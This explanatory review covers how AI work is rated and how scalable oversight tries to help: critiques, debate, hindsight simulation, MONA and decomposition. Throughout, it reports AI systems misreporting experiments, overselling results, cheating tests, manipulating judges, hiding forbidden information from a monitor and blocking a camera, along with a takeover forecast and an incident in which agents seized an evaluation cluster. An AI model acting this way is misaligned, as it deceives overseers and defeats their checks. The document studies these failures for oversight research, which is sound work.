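Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs, which can make a lucky run look like a better method. If a change does nothing and scores vary at random, the best of ten runs will still score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Both models noted the problem in their transcripts. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described their methods in detail without making clear that these did little or came from earlier work.

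The training data of a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, probably included the human method. The model searched the code for the method's initials, then got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method. It did not mention the method either.

Owen and Bye did not find the first two write-ups directly untrue, so a rater could have confirmed each sentence and still come away with the wrong impression. Litvak's *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) suggests that omissions are hard to catch. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information.

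Access to the underlying work makes audits of research much more accurate. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a test by Luo and colleagues on a balanced set of cases, some with hidden flaws in the method. Audits of the manuscript alone were right 53.7% of the time, hardly better than guessing, and including records of the work raised this to 81.5%.

Epoch AI's test does not show that human ratings taught the models to oversell their work. The models' task was to raise a measured score, and companies also train agents on automatic checks, which could teach the same habit. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of the behaviour was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence.

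### What the experts caught

In a second case, the agents' write-ups were poor but apparently honest. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days and a $3,000 budget for model use. One of each paper's original authors then graded the agent's version as a conference reviewer would. One version received 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

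A hurried rater would have found much to like, since the agents surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result. The reviewers questioned whether the experiments could support the conclusions. In one paper, the agent tried a few ways of using a model's internal signals to detect a change in data, then concluded that no such signal would work. The reviewer called this "proof by example". The other paper relied on personality traits that appeared hand-picked, and its prose was so hedged that the reviewer struggled to tell what the agent had done. Both reviewers had spent months on the same question, so they knew which choices needed to be justified.

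AI reviewers raised many of the same objections but listed them among numerous minor ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. One lenient reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. The other tools and the agents' own reviewer were much more critical, yet both agents cited the lenient tool's recommendation in their final reports. A rater who relied on those reports would have started with too favourable an impression.

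Kirgis and colleagues found no significant sign that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments to get a better verdict. The agents had abandoned several claims that were more marketable when the evidence went against them. Subordinate agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught it each time. The papers failed because of the agents' bad judgement, which a rater without expertise can overlook as easily as deceit.

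Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers had their own preferred approaches and knew that an AI system had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. Newer models seem to do better, at least on honesty. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) analyses a benchmark of 135 agent-written papers, in which an AI judge with access to each agent's files checked, for instance, whether reported numbers matched recorded outputs. Only 21 papers passed every integrity check. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, reports that none of the 15 papers by Opus 4.8 passed, while 11 of the 15 by GPT-6 Astra did. However, GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, and none of the 135 papers met the benchmark's full standard, which includes scientific quality.

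### Christiano's forecast

In October 2026, the news site BetaKit reported that Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 work on RLHF, considers the method "extremely difficult to scale" and thinks it "will probably break down at some point". He also predicted that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will have to rely on AI systems to review other AI systems. He offered no ready replacement for RLHF, and put the chance that the Alignment Research Center's work succeeds closer to 10% than to 50%.

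In November Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, where he argued that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to him, current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalising this sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. One of his main examples is an incident in which agents OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running their evaluation.

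That incident is better evidence about what agents will do for a score than about raters, because it does not depend on anyone misjudging a run. The claim about penalties is more relevant to RLHF, because raters can penalise only the cheating they notice.

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), economists at the University of Zurich, are more confident about having AI systems check AI work, though they do not discuss RLHF. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, they measured how many known errors in policy research automatic reviewers can find. The best reviewers found 99% by July 2026, up from about 30% eighteen months earlier, and they think this may mark a new era for such tools. If that result carried over to agents' work in general, relying on AI reviewers would be less risky than Christiano fears. However, Litvak's best reviewer found only 71% of a different set of errors, so performance still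 depends heavily on the material. Both tests also used errors that the researchers already knew about, so good results are weaker evidence of how well a reviewer would check an agent that has trained against it.

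## Trials of ways to help raters or need them less

AI reviewers can also assist a human rater instead of replacing one. This is a form of scalable oversight, a term for methods meant to let people supervise work they could not reliably judge unaided. Other methods change when raters judge, how much they judge at once, or who supplies the labels, but each still relies on somebody's judgement at some point.

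### Critiques

The checklist interface described earlier made agents' work quicker to review without adding new information, whereas a critique tells the rater what may be wrong. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticise summaries, and people who read the critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed. Jan Leike, who worked on the project at OpenAI, wrote in the essay *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that people found 50% more flaws with the critiques. Leike suspected that this was because the raters had not been very careful, or because even a weak model is good at noticing random flaws.

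OpenAI then turned to code. Training a critic by RLHF is awkward because raters may not know whether a bug it reports is real. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, dealt with this by planting the bugs:

1. A contractor adds a subtle bug to a program that a model has written, and records what it is.
2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
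3. The contractor ranks several critiques of the altered program, already knowing where the bug is.
4. A reward model learns to predict the rankings, and the new critic trains against it.

The resulting critic, CriticGPT, caught many more planted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. Raters also preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on programs where a model had made the errors naturally. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless, which is direct evidence that a deployed system's labels contained mistakes.

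CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, and longer critiques contained more of these false reports. Contractors who started from its draft critiques often deleted comments and seldom added any. Together, they and CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones.

The rater therefore still has to tell a real fault from an imaginary one, but that is easier than finding the fault unaided. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, most people who missed a silent defect had never tested the relevant risk, and they might have learned what to test from a critique. A critique would have helped less when people misread output that revealed the defect. Planting bugs is also limited because contractors can plant only bugs they can think of. The same objection appears in the SmartVault thought experiment, against training a reporter on deceptions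 that a human operator had devised.

### Debate

A critic's objections are more useful if the judge can weigh them against a defence, as in debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether this helps a weaker model label a stronger model's answers. The judge saw one of the following:

- the problem and the proposed answer
- the same, plus the proposer's defence of its answer, an arrangement called consultancy
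- the answer, the defence, and the arguments of a critic that was free to agree or disagree

The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, all with known answers. The main measure, macro-F1, averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 75% of answers are right, a judge that accepts every answer has an accuracy of 75% but a macro-F1 of 0.43.

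| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debate compared with consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +7.3 or +14.0 points, depending on the prompt |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

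In the three pairings where debate helped, it cut the judge's false positive rate by 7.3 to 10 percentage points and barely changed how often the judge rejected right answers. A defence without a critic made judges more willing to agree, whether the answer was right or wrong.

Debate also beat the answer alone on these three pairings. The critic was better at spotting wrong answers than the unaided judge, and a judge that heard the critic scored within 3 points of the critic. On the other two pairings the critic was no better than the judge, so it had nothing to add. These judges also checked less for themselves when they heard a critic. In a sample of correct verdicts by gpt-oss-20B, the judge had worked through the problem itself in 16% to 31% of cases with a critic, compared with 67% to 82% under the two formats without one.

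Rebuttals made almost no difference. On the successful pairings, a judge that read only the opening statements reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time as one that read the whole debate. The benefit came from one independent check by a better checker, which uses fewer resources than a debate. Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings, and they did not train a policy on the improved labels.

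In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind trained one model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise its own solutions, while a weaker model with fixed weights acted as judge. The model's reward as solver was the share of the judge's eight votes in the solver's favour, and its reward as critic was the remaining share.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
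|---|---|
| Judge sees the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge sees the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Program checks the final answer | 77.3% |

The critique recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer-checker. Its effect over the rest of training matters more, because developers who lack the right answers cannot tell when to stop. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for many more steps. Part of this stability may come from slower training, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate.

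In early runs, the critic also learned to exploit the judge by writing longer and longer critiques, until it won on almost every problem, including those the solver had got right. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting critiques to at most 150 words, which also prevented the critic from explaining complicated faults. They expect players trained through debate to end up manipulating the judge unless developers restrict them.

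There is less evidence on human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as the safety concerns around mirror life. Roughly half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. After they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy changed little after hearing from a single adviser assigned the false answer half of the time (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

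Debate slightly improved people's accuracy. The percentages suggest that 92 people judged these debates. If so, the 95% interval for their final accuracy runs from about 47% to 68%, which includes the accuracy expected from guessing. Groups that combined their answers by weighted voting did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall was not quite significant.

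All forms of debate assume that the judge can tell a sound objection from a merely plausible one, and will make the effort to do so. A hurried rater who takes the critic's word for it is in much the same position as gpt-oss-20B.

### Rating after the consequences

A rater who judges advice on the spot has to guess how it will turn out, and the adviser can influence the guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulate the consequences and show them to the rater first. The name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Their main test is an online marketplace:

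1. A chatbot that can see the features of three products advises a customer who cannot.
2. The customer buys one of the products or none.
3. A language model simulates what happens next. For instance, the customer may discover that a new television lacks 8K resolution.
4. A rater who knows the outcomes compares two such episodes, and training continues as in RLHF.

The customer's true utility is −1 for a product that fails the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest costs $400 gives a utility of 0.8.

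In one episode, the customer wanted 8K resolution, but no television had it. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did. A customer who believes this and buys one leaves satisfied but with a utility of −1. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that none was suitable, so the customer can leave without buying, for a utility of 0.

This happened throughout training. With immediate ratings, satisfaction climbed steadily while true utility fell below zero. With simulated hindsight, both rose and utility ended above zero. Tests on restaurant recommendations and course advice gave similar results. However, Llama-3.1-70B, rather than people, generated the ratings in training, and it also simulated the world. In a later user study with real people, the hindsight-trained chatbot led to better purchases and more satisfaction.

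The simulation does not have to be accurate in every detail. If it does not depend on what the chatbot said, its mistakes are the same whether the chatbot lied or told the truth, so the chatbot gains nothing by lying. But it does have to expose the fault. A missing screen resolution becomes obvious as soon as the customer turns the television on. The faulty login check described earlier, which admitted people it should have blocked, would show up only if the simulation included an intruder. If the simulator has no information about a flaw, it cannot help the rater detect it.

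### Approving steps in advance

Rewarding an agent for good outcomes gives it an incentive to fake them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, therefore recommend basing rewards on foresight rather than hindsight. In their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, an overseer scores each step by how useful it looks for the rest of the task, and later results do not affect that step's reward.

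Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA maximises: reward now + the overseer's approval of this step

One of the environments is a grid where an agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the run when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 points per step. It can block the camera with a box to keep the run going and earn points for both boxes.

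Suppose pushing in one box takes 5 steps, and blocking the camera and pushing in both takes 15. The first plan scores 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 points and the second scores 2 − 0.15 = 1.85, so ordinary training favours blocking the camera.

Suppose that, under MONA, the overseer's approval of a step equals what the run would earn from the next position if the agent then followed the intended plan. After a step towards the hole, four steps remain and approval is 0.96. After a step towards blocking the camera, the intended plan needs six more steps and approval is 0.94. Subtracting the 0.01 penalty for the step itself gives 0.95 and 0.93, so the agent heads for the hole. This comparison does not include the 1.85 points available from the trick.

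*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) confirmed the contrast from the published data, with a cheating rate of 91.5% under ordinary training and zero under MONA. With ideal approval scores, the MONA agent did what the designers intended 99.9% of the time. The paper then replaced those scores with scores from a learned model. In small pilot runs, the best calibrated version still never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. A low rate of cheating is therefore not enough to recommend a method, because an agent can avoid cheating by achieving very little.

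In the invented example, using MONA lowers measured reward by 0.9 points, all of it from behaviour nobody wanted. It would also rule out a good plan that the overseer did not understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but proved to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have rejected it. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the day because the risk it guards against was still limited.

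Another of their experiments shows why approval must not depend on results. A language model had to rewrite a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right decision perfectly and cash flow only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances favourably for one nationality and doubtfully for another. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality detected almost nothing. MONA prevented this, and the model's decisions were about as good as they could be without the forbidden information. But when the researchers based approval of the rewritten text on the decision that a fixed copy of the model then made, the model again hid nationality in its descriptions.

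Whether raters should see outcomes therefore depends on the kind of failure. Hindsight suits the lying shop assistant, because its trick takes only one reply and MONA does nothing against single-step tricks. MONA is useful when an early step sets up a trick that brings reward at a later step. For example, if the agent that hides error messages redirects them in a separate step, the overseer can refuse to approve that step, and the step gets no reward for the clean log that appears later. If a single command both installs the software and hides the errors, MONA doesn't help unless the overseer notices what the command does. Simulated hindsight could expose the trick in both cases, provided the simulated user tries to run the software.

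MONA still assumes that the overseer can judge individual steps, so developers have to make each step small enough to judge. The agent also still has a reason to make a step look more useful than it is. Farquhar and colleagues prove only that it has no incentive to influence later steps and rewards.

### Dividing the task

Task decomposition divides finished work into parts small enough for a person to check, then combines the verdicts. Recursive reward modelling adds AI assistants, which raters first train on tasks they can judge alone. The assistants then help raters judge harder tasks, and those ratings train stronger assistants. For example, a person rating two days of an agent's programming might read one assistant's report on the login system and another's comparison of the program with the user's request.

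Leike's essay bases this approach on the claim that evaluating work is easier than producing it. If so, a person with assistants has an advantage over a similarly capable AI system that did the work, and the process can move on to harder tasks. The success of critiques made Leike more confident in the approach. Leike expected it to work long enough to supervise a large amount of research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), but not indefinitely.

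Small errors add up when an overall verdict depends on judging many parts correctly. If raters check 20 parts and have an independent 98% chance of judging each one correctly, they have a 67% chance of judging all 20 correctly. That may still be far better than judging the whole job at once. Checking parts separately can also miss faults, since two components may each pass inspection but fail when they work together. Somebody has to know which parts matter and how to combine the verdicts on them.

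### Different labels from different people

When no single rater knows enough to confirm an answer, several specialists may still be able to rule answers out. For example, a cardiologist who cannot diagnose a patient may be sure that the heart is not the cause. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI system's accuracy from judgments of this kind.

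Suppose a question has K possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. The method sends the question to one specialist at random, who says whether the answer lies in that field. Most replies only exclude one option. An AI system that is right never picks the excluded option, and one that is wrong picks it once in every K − 1 cases on average. If there are four options and the system picks the excluded one 10% of the time, it must be wrong about 30% of the time. In general,

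estimated accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

where q is the share of these questions on which the system avoided the excluded option. Here q is 0.9 and the estimate is 70%.

These labels are plentiful but less informative than ordinary ones. If a system is 70% accurate and each question has four options, estimating its accuracy takes about 386 of these labels to match the precision of 100 ordinary labels. With ten options, it takes about 1,240. Yin and colleagues tried the method on medical and financial questions. They also used the estimates to guide an automatic search for better agent designs, which improved performance.

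The method assumes that specialists are right about their own fields, and the formula magnifies their mistakes. With four options, an error of one percentage point in q changes the estimate by three percentage points. The method also needs a list of options of which exactly one is correct. An agent's run may have several faults or none, so the formula does not apply directly to judging agents.

Another way to use scarce expertise is to buy a few reliable labels and many cheap ones. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) assigned imaginary prices of $1 to each correct label and $0.10 to each guess from a small model. They then trained a larger model on yes-or-no language tasks, first with the guesses and then with the correct labels.

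| Budget | Best accuracy | Cheap labels as a share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Buying only guesses worked best on very small budgets, a mixture of guesses and correct labels on medium ones, and only correct labels on large ones. The $257 budget, split about evenly, would buy roughly 1,200 guesses and 135 correct labels. In a separate test, larger models needed fewer correct labels. Ten were enough for GPT-4o-mini to reach 92% on a standard exam benchmark, though its earlier training may have made that benchmark unusually easy.

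For agents, the cheap labels might be quick ratings and the expensive ones expert audits. The experiment only partly supports that plan, because its cheap labels came from a small model, whose mistakes may be easier to unlearn than people's, and its expensive labels were correct by definition. If a fault in an agent's work fools the experts too, both sets of labels will be wrong.

Mallen and Belrose also tried buying correct labels for the examples the model was least certain about. At a budget of $257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%. The method might miss the errors that matter most here, because a model that has learned a mistake that most raters make may be quite certain of it.

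Developers can also correct for errors in the ratings they already have, for example by modelling what raters believed. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, in which a language model estimates how likely each rating is to reflect a known cognitive bias, and training gives suspect ratings less weight. In tests, this reduced the trained model's preference for biased answers even when about three quarters of the labels were biased. The method relies on the language model recognising the bias, and a log that shows no problems can mislead a rater whose reasoning is not biased.

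### Automatic checks

Unsupervised elicitation, in which a model labels its own training data, avoids human raters. So do automatic checks, such as software tests and programs that compare an answer with a stored solution. Fatigue does not affect these checks, and they cost almost nothing to repeat. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, training with the answer-checker produced the most accurate solver.

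A check measures only what its designers thought to include. Farquhar and colleagues gave a model programming problems and had it write both the tests and the solution. Another model rewarded each test for being valid and correct, but did not check whether the tests covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the first model learned to write tests that all had the same correct output. For a function that decides whether a number is prime, ten tests with prime numbers would all be correct, and a program that always answers "yes" would pass them. The measured reward rose, but the programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests and higher on the researchers' tests.

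Agents may also try to cheat the check. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites company figures for coding tasks that have no solution. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of cases by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29%. These rates do not apply to normal work, because an impossible task leaves no honest way to pass. They do show that an agent can pass a test without doing the task when the task is hard enough.

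Tests are sometimes wrong. While running debates on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, Elasky and colleagues found tests that did not match the written instructions, and they compiled a corrected version. They regard tests, judges and critics as complementary. When a test replaces a rater, someone still has to judge what to test, and that person has to foresee how the work could fail before seeing it. This is often possible for a sorting program, but much less so for a research conclusion.

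### Research that is hard to judge

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, doubt that debate or decomposition will work for some of the research that AI companies most want to automate. Their example is research into whether the next AI system is safe, which includes tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which people's judgement is systematically wrong. One such task is deciding how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned test model reveals about a different, more capable system.

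When the research is split into parts, some parts still require judgements of this kind. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but say that nobody knows how often this is true. Combining the parts is also difficult, because their errors may be related.

Suppose ten studies test for a dangerous fault and each has a 50% chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, all ten miss it about once in 1,000 cases. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 20% chance of being false, and every study misses the fault when the assumption is false, the chance that they all miss it is at least 20%. A rater could check each study separately, find each one sound, and still be far too confident in the combined result. Existing forms of debate treat a claim as a chain of deductions and have no good way to account for such shared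 assumptions.

This is an argument rather than an experiment. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing it on work that only experts can grade, or on finished research too recent to be in the model's training data.

Leike's essay gives the main reply, that judging work is usually easier than doing it. People can tell which of two smartphones is better even if they could not design a better one. Writing a paper for the NeurIPS machine learning conference takes at least 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12 in total, yet two committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time.

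That figure includes agreement by chance. If committees accept a quarter of papers, they would agree 62.5% of the time by chance, which makes the kappa about 0.39, lower than for any of the judgements of agents' success described earlier. Two committees can also both accept a bad paper. Still, reviewers clearly learn something about a paper in a small fraction of the time the work took.

Leike lists exceptions to his claim that work is easier to evaluate than to produce, including work that someone has built to deceive. The dispute is largely about how much of an AI system's work falls under these exceptions. One commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a related post, argued that good work can be hard to recognise but still easier to recognise than to produce. Another objected that this advantage disappears when a system is trained to impress the reviewer, because the training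 also rewards whatever fools the reviewer. Human authors also write to please reviewers, but they are not trained on thousands of reviewers' judgments.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith divides alignment research by how people can check it. Carlsmith is optimistic about research that can be tested with experiments or formal methods, because people have a fairly good record of judging ordinary science. Carlsmith also hopes that doing a lot of this testable research would help with the remaining conceptual research.

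In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike, by then at Anthropic, reported little progress on hard tasks without clear standards, although the company's oversight research had focused on them for much of 2025. Leike thought AI systems might still be able to do alignment research, because many of its problems have measurable results and people can still read and understand the work of a system about as capable as themselves. A reader replied that even a measurable project involves dozens of small judgements, such as what to plot and which patterns to report, and that checking them all would be impractical.
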